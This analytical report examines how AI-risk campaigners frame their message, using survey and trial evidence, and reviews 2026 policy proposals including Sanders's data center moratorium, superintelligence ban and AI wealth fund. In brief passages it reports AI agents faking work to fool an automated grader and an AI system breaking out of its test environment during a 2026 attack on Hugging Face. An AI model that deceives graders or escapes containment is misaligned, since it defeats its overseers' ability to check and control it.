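In separate focus groups, some participants arrived at an anti-corporate explanation on their own. One from Illinois complained that "tech bros" see only dollar signs, and one from Florida said capitalism cannot run without exploiting free or cheap labor. Both belonged to a group the researchers call Tech-Positive Urbanites, many of whom have mid-level office jobs and fear losing them. Members of this group also talked about AI as part of a wider loss of control, apparently over their own lives and livelihoods. AI safety researchers use "loss of control" to describe machines that people cannot correct, so a campaigner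 who uses the phrase with this audience may win agreement without conveying that danger.

Jobs ranked first, but focus group participants, who cared a great deal about losing work, rarely connected it with politics. They tended to think it was up to them to retrain or protect their position. A message that only warns about layoffs may therefore lead people to retrain rather than protest. The anti-corporate framing could help because it presents layoffs as companies' decisions, which people could oppose or reverse. Nobody has tested whether it has that effect, but this is a better reason to use the framing than anything in the ranking.

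### The most progressive group in the survey

In June 2025, before testing the messages, the Seismic Foundation surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries: the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. Trippenbach and colleagues sorted respondents into twenty groups by their answers to fifteen questions about values and attitudes. They then chose five groups whose members were more likely to take civic action and either worried more about AI or felt their jobs were more exposed to it.

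One of these groups, the World Guardians, is the study's closest match to a progressive audience. It represents about 31 million people, who are generally affluent, slightly older and socially progressive. They vote, follow the news and sign petitions. They distrust AI developers, and 60 percent think AI has too little regulation, the highest share of any group.

Jobs may be the wrong issue to lead with for these people. They feel less threatened by losing their own work than by AI worsening problems they already care about, especially climate change. Majorities worry about AI making decisions in war (57 percent) and in politics (54 percent). Trippenbach and colleagues observe that existential risk concerns this group when it adds to existential dangers they already recognize. The Common Dreams essay that called on progressives to confront AI links it to such dangers, since its writer came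 to the subject from movements against war, racism and colonialism.

The researchers chose these groups partly because their members were already inclined to act, so the survey does not show that any message would move them. Trippenbach and colleagues showed the 18 messages to a different sample and do not report how the World Guardians would have ranked them, so a campaign aimed at progressives cannot assume that the national ranking applies to its audience.

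It also cannot assume that the public as a whole hates AI companies. In the five countries, 42 percent of respondents thought AI developers did not have the public's interests and safety in mind, 33 percent thought they did, and the remaining quarter gave neither answer.

### The British trial

Unlike a ranking, a randomized trial compares people who read one message with similar people who read another. Social Change Lab ran one in Britain in March 2026 with 3,467 adults and registered its plan in advance, which makes it harder to pick out flattering results afterward. The published figures come secondhand from the post *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*. According to the post, the lab measured people's willingness to act after they had read about different harms from AI and combined the results in an index.

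| Harm | American ranking, October 2025 | British index, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | Not tested | 100 |
| Jobs | First of six | 58 |
| Children | Second of six | Not tested separately |
| Relationships | Not tested separately | 38 |
| Extinction | Last of six | 14 |

Extinction did worst in both countries, even though the two studies used different methods and had different sponsors. This is the strongest evidence against putting it first. The studies found different best alternatives, partly because the American one had no messages about water, electricity or pollution. Campaigners who conclude from the American test that jobs should come first therefore have no comparison of jobs with data centers in that country.

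The lab probably scaled the index to the harm with the greatest effect, the environment, which has a score of exactly 100. Extinction's score of 14 does not mean that 14 percent of readers were willing to act. If reading about the environment raised willingness to act by 5 percentage points, reading about extinction would have raised it by less than 1 point. If the environment raised it by 50 points, extinction would have raised it by 7. The post does not include the underlying numbers.

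More than a quarter of the participants, at least 867 people, signed a real petition for AI regulation by the end of the study. Signatures are better evidence of mobilization than stated intentions, but this figure covers everyone in the trial, so it cannot show which harm led people to sign or how many would have signed without reading anything.

The trial's size also limits what it can establish. Social Change Lab's *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, an earlier funding proposal, planned experiments with eight groups each. If the British trial kept that design, each group had about 430 people. With a quarter of them signing, chance alone could easily produce a gap of nearly 6 percentage points between two groups.

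Gaps of that size would be unusually large for this kind of research, judging by work on climate change. Voelkel, Ashokkumar and colleagues tested ten well-known strategies on 13,544 Americans in *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages*. Six strategies changed several attitudes by 1 to 4 percentage points, and the effects varied little by party. If messages about AI work about as well, campaigners should expect modest gains from choosing the best one. To reliably detect a 2-point difference in petition signatures, starting from 25 percent, researchers would need about 7,500 people in each group, more than twice as many as the whole British trial had.

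The trial also reportedly found that anger was the only emotion that predicted action, and that people were more willing to act against a harm that was happening now or that affected others they felt responsible for. People are usually angry at somebody, so this result favors a campaign that names the companies over one that describes extinction as a misfortune that might happen to everybody. But the study observed that angry people acted more, which does not show that making people angry will make them act.

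The news can change what makes people angry. Anger about child safety rose in participants' written answers during the peak week of the scandal over fake nude images generated by Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's AI company. Both the American and British studies came before the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. Judging by the Engagious groups, many Americans would now give a different rank to a message about an AI system breaking out of its test environment.

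### Has concern about loss of control collapsed?

The forum post claims that the Seismic Foundation's survey in five countries found that public concern about loss of control fell from 67 to 36 percent in two years. If this were true, concern would have nearly halved during two years of warnings about extinction, and that would be the best available argument for dropping such warnings.

The foundation's own researchers, Trippenbach and colleagues, cite the same survey and a 2023 British government survey, but write that concern is "holding steady" at around 60 percent. A collapse would strengthen their case against leading with extinction, so they had reason to report one. Perhaps the post compared answers to two differently worded questions. Until someone explains the discrepancy, it is safer to rely on the people who ran the survey.

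The post makes another error, which is a reason to treat its account of the British trial with care. It wrongly credits Trippenbach and colleagues with the idea that a story needs a hero, a victim and somebody to rescue, and that extinction offers none of these. They proposed instead that people avoid thinking about their own death, underestimate how quickly exponential growth adds up, and engage less with dangers they cannot relate to their own experience. They acknowledge that nobody has tested these explanations directly on warnings about AI.

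If the last explanation is right, warnings of catastrophe could still work. *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, changed opinion even though it was about mass death. Trippenbach and colleagues attribute this to the images of Hiroshima that every viewer knew and to living memories of bombed cities. An AI disaster could give future warnings a similar reference point.

Extinction's last place in the ranking is easier to interpret given that around 60 percent of people consistently say they worry about losing control of AI. Many of them also consider catastrophe unlikely, and when researchers asked people to name important problems without prompting, they mentioned AI far less often than war, climate change or unemployment. Extinction therefore ranks last more because it does not seem urgent than because people have never heard the warning or reject it outright.

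Google searches followed the same pattern. According to Trippenbach and colleagues, few people searched for "AI extinction" even after the 2023 statement signed by the heads of the leading laboratories. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until August 2025, when the press reported on Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had died by suicide after long conversations with a chatbot. The researchers concede that search data are a crude measure, since people can look up a subject out of curiosity and soon forget it. Still, news of Raine's death apparently prompted more searches about AI rules than any warning about extinction had.

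### Should campaigners name the companies?

FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026), a guide for researchers and advocates, recommends moving away from narratives centered on corporate interests and inevitable harms. It advises them to explain instead how people can design AI transparently, so that it reduces bias, empowers marginalized communities and serves the public.

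The advice suits the guide's purpose, which is to help the public understand that AI could be made differently. A campaign against superintelligence aims instead to convince people that a danger exists and to win support for stopping it. But in both cases, a story in which companies are all-powerful and harm is certain gives listeners no reason to act. Some liberals in the Engagious groups were already this resigned, predicting that companies would ignore any rules. A message that blames companies therefore probably needs to include an example of something that has stopped a company before.

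Data centers provide such examples. According to the forum post, a petition with more than 1,800 signatures stopped one in a small Pennsylvania town, while PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of the most powerful systems, drew about 300 people to its largest protest ever, in London in February 2026. The comparison favors the petition because signing takes much less time than attending a protest, but the petitioners were also opposing something they could see.

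The evidence that people agree with criticism of AI companies is stronger than the evidence that it changes their minds. In the voter survey by the Institute for Family Studies, an American think tank that promotes marriage and family life, one of the two most popular statements was that AI works against the working man and serves to install "a rich and powerful elite". Similar language thus appeals well beyond the left. Diffusion.Au's *UK AI Compass* quotes Diane, a former teacher in Lancashire, as saying that AI is "for those people up there, it's not for us."

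Neither statement mentions extinction. Both show that people accept the anti-corporate argument about who gains from AI, but not whether they would also accept that those who gain might get everyone killed.

Polls can also exaggerate hostility to companies by offering a lopsided choice. Gizmodo's *Americans Recognize AI as a Wealth Inequality Machine, Pollsters Find* reports that nearly 60 percent of respondents wanted the government to help workers who lose their jobs to AI. The alternative was to give technology companies incentives to compete with other countries, "even if it allows tech companies to profit while eliminating jobs". Few people would choose the second option as worded, whatever they thought of the industry.

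Abel Brodeur, an economist at the University of Ottawa, and his co-authors tested environmental messages about AI and energy in an online experiment. Negative messages raised support for regulation and lowered support for government subsidies. It made little difference whether the message came from a scientist or a journalist.

This result helps campaigners who want to start with data centers, but positive messages also worked, raising support for subsidies and interest in buying appliances that use AI. A company can therefore answer the environmental complaint by claiming to be efficient or by actually using less energy. If it succeeds, it may win over some of its critics without making its AI any safer.

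### Does concern carry over?

Some advocates who start with present harms hope that people who join a campaign about layoffs will come to worry about extinction. Others hope that laws passed in response to layoffs or teenagers' deaths will also reduce the risk of catastrophe, whether or not the laws' supporters care about that risk.

Trippenbach and colleagues make the link through policy. A chatbot's part in a suicide might prompt testing before release, independent audits and liability, and they point out that these measures would also build institutions that could deal with larger dangers. Their model is the environmental movement, in which separate worries about air quality, wildlife and energy security eventually became a single political cause. The forum post cites the case of Molly Russell, a British girl whose death a coroner attributed partly to online content. Her father's campaign,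 which began with what Instagram had shown her, led to a broad online safety law that regulators can keep extending.

These precedents do not show that a law prompted by a narrow harm will reach the larger one. Trippenbach and colleagues warn that a campaign could stall at parental controls or age limits, which would calm the public without building anything more general. Britain's online safety law covered many harms beyond the first, but they were of the same kind, harmful material on social media. To help prevent extinction, a law about chatbots would have to cover a different kind of danger, in systems the public may never use, such as a research model inside a laboratory.

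Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* credits climate campaigners with making a global problem tangible by tying it to immediate harms like traffic pollution. Their task was easier than linking AI's present harms to extinction. Exhaust fumes damage the lungs of people nearby and also warm the planet, so taking cars off the road helps with both. But some narrow remedies address only the local harm, such as catalytic converters, which remove much of what causes smog but leave the carbon dioxide.

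Many remedies for AI's present harms would not reduce the risk of extinction. If residents object to a proposed data center because of its noise, water use and effect on electricity prices, the company can put up a wall, recycle the water and build its own power plant. The residents would have won, but the company could still train the same model there. Those concessions would not satisfy residents who objected because nobody should build such systems without public consent. This is the main advantage of arguing that present harms and extinction risk have a common cause, rather than using present harms to draw people into the issue, since a complaint about who decides is harder to settle with such concessions.

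A campaign that links these issues is also harder to win, because residents who would unite against noise from a data center may split over capitalism or extinction, and the company behind it needs to persuade only some of them. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* warns that AI safety could lose support in one party if it becomes the other party's cause, as it says happened to climate change in the United States. It recommends talking to parents, farmers and software developers in terms each group recognizes.

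Another objection is that a movement's founders may lose control of it. Leicht argues in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* that safety advocates who try to raise public interest in AI and turn it into political pressure are "summoning spirits" they cannot control. People who join because they are worried about jobs will want laws about jobs. Some of those laws might do nothing about catastrophic risk, and others might use up the political attention that a law about it would need. Trippenbach and colleagues agree with Leicht that a movement devoted narrowly to AI safety is a bad idea, but conclude that a broader one is necessary because politicians will otherwise listen mainly to the industry.

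PauseAI draws nearly the opposite conclusion. It argues that policymakers lack a constituency that cares about existential risk itself, and that the answer is to create one. It recalls a member of the European Parliament who agreed with its case but said she could not act without public support.

The way legislators bargain gives some support to this view. Suppose a bill would pay workers whom AI displaces and also ban the development of superintelligence, and the industry offers to accept a larger payment if legislators drop the ban. Union members who joined the campaign over layoffs have good reason to agree, and only people who fear superintelligence will insist on keeping the ban. If the campaign recruited people over jobs and never raised the larger danger, nobody in the negotiations would refuse. Members who believed that both problems came from the same companies might refuse, or they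 might decide to take the companies' money while they could.

No study has followed people for long enough to find out whether concern about layoffs carries over to catastrophic AI risk. Researchers could give information about layoffs to one group but not another, wait a month, and then offer everyone two petitions, one to compensate workers and one to limit the most powerful AI systems. If the information increased signatures only for the first petition, concern would not have carried over. According to Waging Nonviolence (2025), protests over particular harms have so far stayed scattered and local and have not come together around the larger risks. Protesters may not have heard the connection, or they may have heard it and found it unconvincing.

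## The policies the framing asks for

In 2026 Senator Sanders introduced three bills that apply the anti-corporate framing. The March bill would stop the construction of AI data centers, the June bill would transfer half of every large AI company to the public, and the September bill would pause the most advanced AI and permanently ban superintelligence. None has become law. Campaigners' other demands (licensing, legal liability, antitrust enforcement and bargaining rights for workers) appear in these bills or in essays.

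Most of the measures the framing asks for do much more to lower the chance of a catastrophe than to weaken the companies, or the reverse. The framing implies that one measure should be able to do both, because it traces both dangers to the same companies.

| Demand | Status | Effect on catastrophic risk | Effect on corporate power and present harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium on large AI data centers in general | Senate bill, sent to committee in March 2026 | Slows training gradually, while existing centers keep running | Strong on electricity bills, water and local consent |
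| Moratorium only on centers for the largest training runs | Proposal in an essay | Better aimed, but hard to police | Weak, since other centers go ahead |
| Pause on advanced AI and ban on superintelligence | Bill in committee; Sanders plans to revive it in January 2027 | The strongest of all, if other countries follow | Weak on products already in use |
| Licensing and liability | Licensing is in the September bill; liability remains a general demand | Licensing strong; liability deters only smaller disasters | Liability helps victims; licensing may protect large firms |
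| Antitrust action | Existing law, plus a separation rule in the June bill | Could raise or lower it | Strong |
| Public ownership of half of each company | Senate bill, June 2026 | A possible veto, with a financial reason not to use it | Shares the wealth; control depends on the commissioners |
| Bargaining rights | Conditions in the March bill | Slight and indirect | Strong where workers have a union |

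### Stopping data centers

The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) would ban building or upgrading AI data centers until Congress passed laws that met a long list of conditions and expressly ended the ban. Those laws would have to require the federal government to review AI products for threats to working families, privacy, civil rights and "the future of humanity" before approving their release. They would also have to prevent AI from displacing workers and share the companies' wealth with the public. A new data center could not raise anyone's electricity bill, harm the environment or receive a subsidy. It would have to create union jobs, and the people living near it could reject it.

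The bill's findings, which give its sponsor's reasons for it, are a short example of the anti-corporate framing. One sentence both quotes Elon Musk's comparison of AI to "summoning the demon" and puts his fortune at $826.6 billion.

Sanders introduced the bill on March 25 and announced it with Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat. The Senate referred it to the Commerce Committee, and four weeks later *S. 4214* (2026), on the tracking site LegisLetter, listed no cosponsors and no further action. More than 100 communities had already passed their own moratoriums, and 12 states were considering one, according to *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), from Sanders's office.

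Of the demands, this one would do the most for people who live near data centers. The Department of Energy estimates that data centers used about 4 percent of the nation's electricity in 2023 and could use 12 percent by 2028. The bill would give residents a veto and quarterly federal reports on each center's water use, noise, emissions and wages.

A freeze on new data centers would do less to prevent catastrophe, at least at first. Companies could keep training models in the centers they already have and improve their methods without new buildings. The freeze would hold them back more each year, because the largest models need ever larger clusters of chips. It would also hurt newcomers more than leaders, since a company with no data center would have to rent from one that had several.

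Critics object that a general freeze also stops harmless computing, which is true for some scientific computing but not for much ordinary computing. The bill covers any site that develops or operates AI models "at scale", and any site above 20 megawatts that uses liquid cooling or can deliver at least 20 kilowatts to a single server rack. A university with a 25-megawatt, liquid-cooled supercomputer for climate research could not upgrade it, even if it never ran an AI model. A bank with 30 megawatts of air-cooled servers drawing 8 kilowatts per rack would not be covered. Congress could answer most of the objection by deleting the test based on power and cooling, though operators would then have more room to argue about what "at scale" means.

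The Common Dreams writer who called on progressives to confront AI would narrow the freeze much further, to new facilities and chips "intended to train the largest frontier models", fearing that a general halt would affect hospitals, universities and communications networks. But a data center that answers customers' questions raises a town's electricity bills just as much as one that trains models. The narrower freeze would also be hard to enforce, because a company could build a center for chatbot traffic and later use it for training. The writer wants builders to disclose a center's computing purpose before approval, which would help only if inspectors later checked how the center was being used.

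Congress could instead write two laws, one freezing construction of the largest training centers and one regulating power and water use at every data center. Each law would address a specific complaint, but the political leverage of a general freeze would be lost. Companies have a stronger reason to accept regulation when they cannot build anything than when they are only barred from building their largest training centers.

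Training might also move abroad. Sanders anticipated this with an export ban that would require the Commerce Department to block shipments of computing hardware for AI data centers to any country without comparable laws. Hardly any country has laws that cover product approval, shared wealth, community vetoes and union construction jobs, so the ban would begin as a nearly worldwide embargo. That would make it hard for American companies to rebuild overseas, but it would not affect chips already there, and it would give other governments a strong reason to develop their own.

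### Pausing advanced AI and banning superintelligence

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act directly targets catastrophic risk. Sanders and Representative Casar announced it on September 3, 2026, and released the text on September 23. It would permanently ban superintelligence and halt work on "advanced" AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Companies would then have to submit plans before developing an advanced system and get approval before releasing it, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

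The definition of superintelligence changed in those three weeks. Sanders and Casar's summary for the first announcement, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, included any system that could "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range" of domains or tasks, or that somebody could easily modify to do so. That wording came close to covering existing products. Axios reported in *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) that OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on the day of the announcement, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the model might qualify as artificial general intelligence, meaning AI roughly as capable as people. The later version, reprinted in the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, covers an AI that "exceeds" human performance across "most domains".

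Both versions also ban any system capable of disempowering humanity, such as by overthrowing the government. Because nobody can safely test for that ability by letting a system try, the bill also prohibits systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify their own functions. According to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*, Casar told reporters that the bill targeted recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build better versions of themselves without human input.

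The clause on precursors could matter more than the ban itself, because it describes things that models already do. In the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents faked some of their work to fool an automated grader. Whether that counts as a capacity to deceive humans would depend on the department's test for deception, which might flag most of the leading models if it were strict and none if it were lenient.

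Under the bill, company decision-makers who recklessly broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison, and the government could seize a company's intellectual property, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* (2026). A company could also face a "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) explains as an order to dissolve and permanently stop doing business.

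Some people inside the industry support the ban. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) quotes Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, who called an existential catastrophe the "most likely outcome" of the current path. Such support helps Sanders answer the charge that only people ignorant of the technology would forbid it, but it doesn't improve the bill's chances much. The bill was unlikely to pass a Republican Congress and was still in committee in the autumn. Bills lapse when a Congress ends, and Sanders said in December that he would revive this one in January, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*.

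The proposal does less to limit corporate power, because it would take the most dangerous decisions away from the companies but leave them their current products, customers and profits. An employer could still replace its call center workers with a chatbot that the law permits.

It would also give a lot of power to whoever runs the department. A cabinet department answers to the president, and in September Donald Trump told the United Nations, "We will only encourage superintelligence." Appointees who shared that view could end the pause by quickly writing weak rules. Only Congress could repeal the ban on superintelligence, but the appointees would decide how to measure superintelligence.

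Others favor milder measures. Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the Stop Rogue AI Act on the day Sanders announced his ban. The bill's guidelines for the safe use of AI agents would be voluntary, Common Dreams notes. The Alliance for Secure AI, a nonprofit that warns the public about AI's risks, praised Sanders and Casar but asked for "a more measured approach".

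OpenAI took a position in between. Jack Phillips (2026), in *Call Me A Radical*, reports that Altman and Brockman called for "evolving limits" on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people, with proof of sufficient safeguards at each new threshold. Under this plan, OpenAI would eventually build the superintelligence that Sanders would ban. Sanders's own sources lean slightly toward a conditional rule, since the March bill quotes an appeal by Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and others for a prohibition that would last until there was broad scientific consensus on safety and "strong public buy-in". The practical gap between the two plans is smaller than it sounds, because Congress can repeal a permanent law. The main difference is that the companies would have to persuade Congress to lift a permanent ban, whereas OpenAI's plan would require them to satisfy whoever judged the safeguards.

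### Licensing and liability

The September bill is largely a licensing law that would require companies to get the government's permission to develop, distribute and release advanced systems. The Common Dreams writer also asks for licenses, along with independent evaluations, inspections and disclosure of serious incidents. Before building anything more capable than humanity, a company would have to "prove—not merely promise" that people could control it. This kind of rule suits catastrophic risk because it applies before the damage happens.

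Licensing can also shield license holders from competition. Suppose testing and paperwork cost $40 million a year. That is 0.2 percent of revenue for a company with $20 billion in sales and 80 percent for one with $50 million, so the larger company might support the rule.

Defenders of licensing can reply that it would apply only to advanced systems, which a company with $50 million in sales could not afford to build, and that the government could pay for the tests. These answers address most of the cost problem, but a licensed company would still have an interest in befriending its regulator, as critics in AI ethics stress.

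A harder conflict concerns open-weight models, such as Amazon's Ergo, which anyone can download, adapt and run. They reduce corporate power by letting small businesses, universities and foreign governments avoid renting AI from a few giants. The September bill would let the department order a dangerous system off the internet or disable it, but no official can recall a file from thousands of private computers. Approval before release would be the last chance to stop such a model, so a regulator worried about catastrophe would have to be strictest with the models that give the public the most independence.

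Liability has support well beyond the left's most radical wing. Riki Parikh, the Alliance for Secure AI's policy director, asked Democrats in Common Dreams (2026) to back "real liability when technology causes harm". The essay on confronting AI limits responsibility to "preventable harms", a phrase that would favor companies in court. If an AI agent hacked a hospital and a patient died, the family's lawyers would have to show what the developer should have done differently with a system that its own builders do not fully understand. Compulsory incident reports would help them, because they might show that staff had seen similar behavior before. Strict liability, under which the developer pays whether or not it was careless, would help more. Sanders's September summary lists punishments for breaking the bill's prohibitions but no compensation for people whom a lawful system hurts.

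### Antitrust action

Progressives who dislike concentrated power usually want to break up the companies that have it, as Schneier does in calling for antitrust enforcement. But none of Sanders's three bills would split an AI laboratory. The June bill comes closest, since it would require companies that run both AI and other businesses to separate them within 90 days.

Whether a breakup makes the race more dangerous depends on what the government separates. If Google had to spin off its AI business from its search engine, the number of AI laboratories would stay the same. The new company would lose the search profits that pay for its research, so it might slow down or turn to investors who wanted quick returns. Splitting one laboratory into two rivals would add a competitor, which usually raises the danger in the race model. Forcing Google and Amazon to sell their shares in Anthropic would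 also tend to raise the danger, because shared ownership reduces enmity.

Antitrust law could also hinder companies that want to slow down together. The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. If three laboratories agreed not to release a more capable model for six months, they would be limiting customers' choice of products, much as a cartel limits supply to raise prices. Good motives might not protect them, since in 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had barred competitive bidding, rejecting its defense that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. Sharing test methods or accident reports carries much less legal risk than agreeing to hold back products.

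The legal risk is mainly in voluntary pacts like the one Amodei proposed. A pause imposed by Congress would not be an agreement between companies, and competitors can legally lobby for one together. Altman and Brockman have said that shared standards are essential to keep cautious companies from ending up "at a competitive disadvantage", and a statute would provide those standards without a pact. Congress could also exempt safety agreements. Progressives would have reason to keep any exemption narrow, since executives who meet to discuss a release date can also discuss prices.

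### Giving the public half

Sanders's June bill, the American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, would impose a one-time tax, paid in shares, that would give the public half of every AI company with at least $200 million in annual AI sales. Smaller companies would owe the tax once their sales reached that threshold. *An End to AI Competition?*, a critique from the American Action Forum, a market-oriented think tank, explains that a company with 100 shares would issue 100 new ones to the Treasury, halving the existing owners' stakes.

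An Independent Commission for Democratic AI would vote the shares. The president would nominate its seven members from a list Congress provides, and the Senate would confirm them. One seat would go to a representative of labor, one to an expert in AI safety and others to experts in privacy and public safety, according to a summary of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*. No party could hold more than four seats. The commission would also place representatives on each company's board, where they could put public safety and workers' welfare ahead of profit without shareholders suing them.

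The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* estimates that the fund could initially pay everyone in America more than $1,000 a year. That is 5 percent of $7 trillion, or $350 billion, divided among about 340 million people. The fund could not sell its shares, so Sanders expects the money to come from company dividends. Private shareholders would receive the same dividends on the other half of the shares, so the companies would have to pay out about $700 billion a year. Sanders acknowledged that many AI companies are not yet profitable.

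The annual payment gives the public a financial stake in faster AI development. If the companies doubled in value by automating more work or releasing more powerful agents, the payment would rise to more than $2,000. If the commission vetoed a dangerous but lucrative model, everyone's check might shrink. A commissioner could tell voters that giving up $300 had made them safer, but they would see only the smaller check, since the disaster never happened.

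Sanders answers that the shares carry votes. He told reporters that the public needs "the ability to stand up and say no", according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026). Half of the votes is enough to defeat a shareholder resolution but not to pass one, and executives usually decide what to train without asking shareholders. The public directors would therefore matter more than the shares. The bill protects them from lawsuits, but a president could still choose commission members friendly to the industry.

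A better defense of the stake comes from the race model. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, the leading company chose a safety level of 0.3, and the chance of disaster was 70 percent. If one public fund owns half of both companies and the rival wins, the losing company's private shareholders still get nothing, but the fund collects half of the rival's prize. The losing company's owners together lose half as much as before, so enmity falls to 0.5. The leader then chooses a safety level of 0.6, and the chance of disaster falls to 40 percent. This optimistically assumes that managers care equally about all their shareholders.

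American Action Forum considers the same effect a defect, because rivals with a common owner may stop competing. It calls common ownership "generally illegal", which is too strong, since index funds lawfully hold shares in most large rivals. The law it cites, Section 8 of the Clayton Act, bars one person from being a director or officer of two competing companies. Sanders's bill would forbid the commission from using its votes to coordinate how companies compete. Public directors could each ask their own company to slow down, but arranging for all the companies to slow down at once might break that rule, so the bill's aim of protecting competition conflicts with slowing the race.

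Roll Call judged the bill unlikely to pass a Republican Congress, but the general idea has some unexpected supporters. OpenAI has proposed a "public wealth fund", Anthropic has suggested national funds with stakes in AI, and Trump has talked of making the public "a partner". All three may prefer the payments to the veto. If Congress kept the payments but dropped the votes, the public would have a reason to want faster growth and no way to stop it.

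### Bargaining rights for workers

Sanders argues that AI companies want to replace workers in general, quoting Amodei's description of AI as a "general labor substitute for humans". In *Artificial intelligence is coming for the working class. We must fight back*, he asks Congress for a shorter workweek with no loss in pay and a guaranteed standard of living that includes housing, health care and education. His bills do less for workers who want to negotiate with their own employers. The March bill would require union labor agreements for building data centers, but its condition about job displacement does not mention bargaining. The PRO Act, a separate and older bill, would make it easier to form a union in any industry. The House passed it in 2021, but the Senate never did.

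Unlike the other demands, bargaining can address present harms without waiting for a regulator. A union contract can require notice before an employer introduces an AI system, limit how the system monitors people, or guarantee retraining. Bargaining has little effect on catastrophic risk. If unions slowed the replacement of people by machines, they would preserve some of the leverage that Kulveit and colleagues expect people to lose, but they would not make a frontier model any safer.

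Employees of the AI companies are a special case because they could refuse to build something dangerous. Scholz and the others who endorsed the September bill took a step in that direction. But during OpenAI's 2023 crisis, the staff, many of whom owned shares, used their leverage to bring Altman back. Employees' collective power makes a laboratory safer only if they want to slow down.

Unions can also gain a stake in growth, as the public would with a wealth fund. If data centers had to provide good union construction jobs, building workers would have a reason to welcome new ones. Sanders's defenders could answer that the March bill also gives neighbors a veto, so the builders' union could not decide alone.

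### If other countries keep going

Nearly every opponent of a pause mentions China. Casar said that some people, including some in the tech industry, reject a mandatory American pause unless other countries agree to one. The March bill uses this position against the executives, quoting Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Amodei, who both said in 2026 that they would support slowing down if others did. Sanders wants an international agreement, which would meet their condition. His September bill would require the new department and the State Department to pursue treaties against superintelligence, but the American ban would not depend on them.

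Sanders brought American and Chinese AI experts together at the Capitol in April. He cites the precedent of Ronald Reagan, an "arch-conservative" who, he says, understood that he had to negotiate a nuclear treaty with Mikhail Gorbachev. That precedent is encouraging for a deal between rivals, but compliance with an AI treaty would be harder to verify. Inspectors can count missiles, while the same data center can train a forbidden model one month and answer customers' questions the next. The Common Dreams writer offers a partial answer, noting that the most advanced chips come from a highly concentrated supply chain and that governments already track many of them. A treaty could begin by counting chips and inspecting the places that hold the most.

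When Trump hosted Chinese President Xi Jinping in September, Sanders urged them to agree to limit AI. The meeting produced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a promise of further talks, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026), but neither limits what anyone may build.

The objection about China is stronger against the permanent ban in Sanders's September bill than against the pause. Trump told the United Nations that the United States leads China "by a lot". If he is right, the United States could pause on its own, because in the race model a large lead allows the leader to be careful. It could spend some months writing safety rules and still be ahead. A permanent ban would outlast any lead, so it would eventually need China's agreement, and American negotiators would have only as long as the lead lasted to get it.

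## How progressive politicians, unions and voters have responded

In interviews, articles and speeches from 2025 and 2026, Bernie Sanders first treated AI as a labor issue and later as a threat to human survival. Most of the candidates and unions that share his view of AI companies have kept to the issues of jobs, electricity bills and children's safety.

### How Sanders came to warn about extinction

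In Gizmodo's 2025 interview *Bernie Sanders Reveals the AI ‘Doomsday Scenario’ That Worries Top Experts*, Sanders said that "the most important issue" was who would benefit from AI. He argued that workers had become far more productive over fifty years while corporations had kept almost all the gains. He wanted workers to receive their share of the next gains as a 32-hour week with no loss of pay. He then turned to mental health and to lonely young people who make friends with chatbots. He mentioned loss of control only when the interviewer asked about the experts he had consulted, naming it as the second matter on which they disagreed, after job losses. He said it was not science fiction, but he gave no opinion of his own on how likely it was, although he did give his own opinion on jobs.

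Late that year Senator Bernie Sanders appeared with Geoffrey Hinton at Georgetown University. Sanders wrote soon afterward in the Guardian that Hinton had told him it was only a matter of time before AI became smarter than people. In the same article he set out questions for Congress, beginning with whether a few of the richest men on earth should decide how AI develops. Other questions covered jobs, democracy, friendship, the environment and war, and the last was whether AI threatens human control of the planet.

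At the end of April 2026 Sanders held a panel at the Capitol with Max Tegmark of MIT, David Krueger of the University of Montreal and, by video from China, Zeng Yi of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance and Xue Lan of Tsinghua University. According to the transcript in Pekingnology's *Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese AI researchers to talk safety cooperation*, he began with the companies' spending and the jobs at risk, then discussed mental health, privacy and elections. He then turned to a danger he said could be "even more frightening", that people might lose control of machines smarter than themselves. He spent most of his opening statement on that danger and complained that the Senate had never seriously discussed it.

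Tegmark and Krueger went further than he did. Tegmark put the risk of ending civilization "a lot higher than 20%" if companies carry on without regulation, and Krueger put it above 50 percent if governments do nothing. These are personal estimates, and Krueger probably overstated the support for them when he said that most leading AI researchers see at least a 10 percent chance of an outcome as bad as extinction. In the 2022 survey that Lovely cited, nearly half did.

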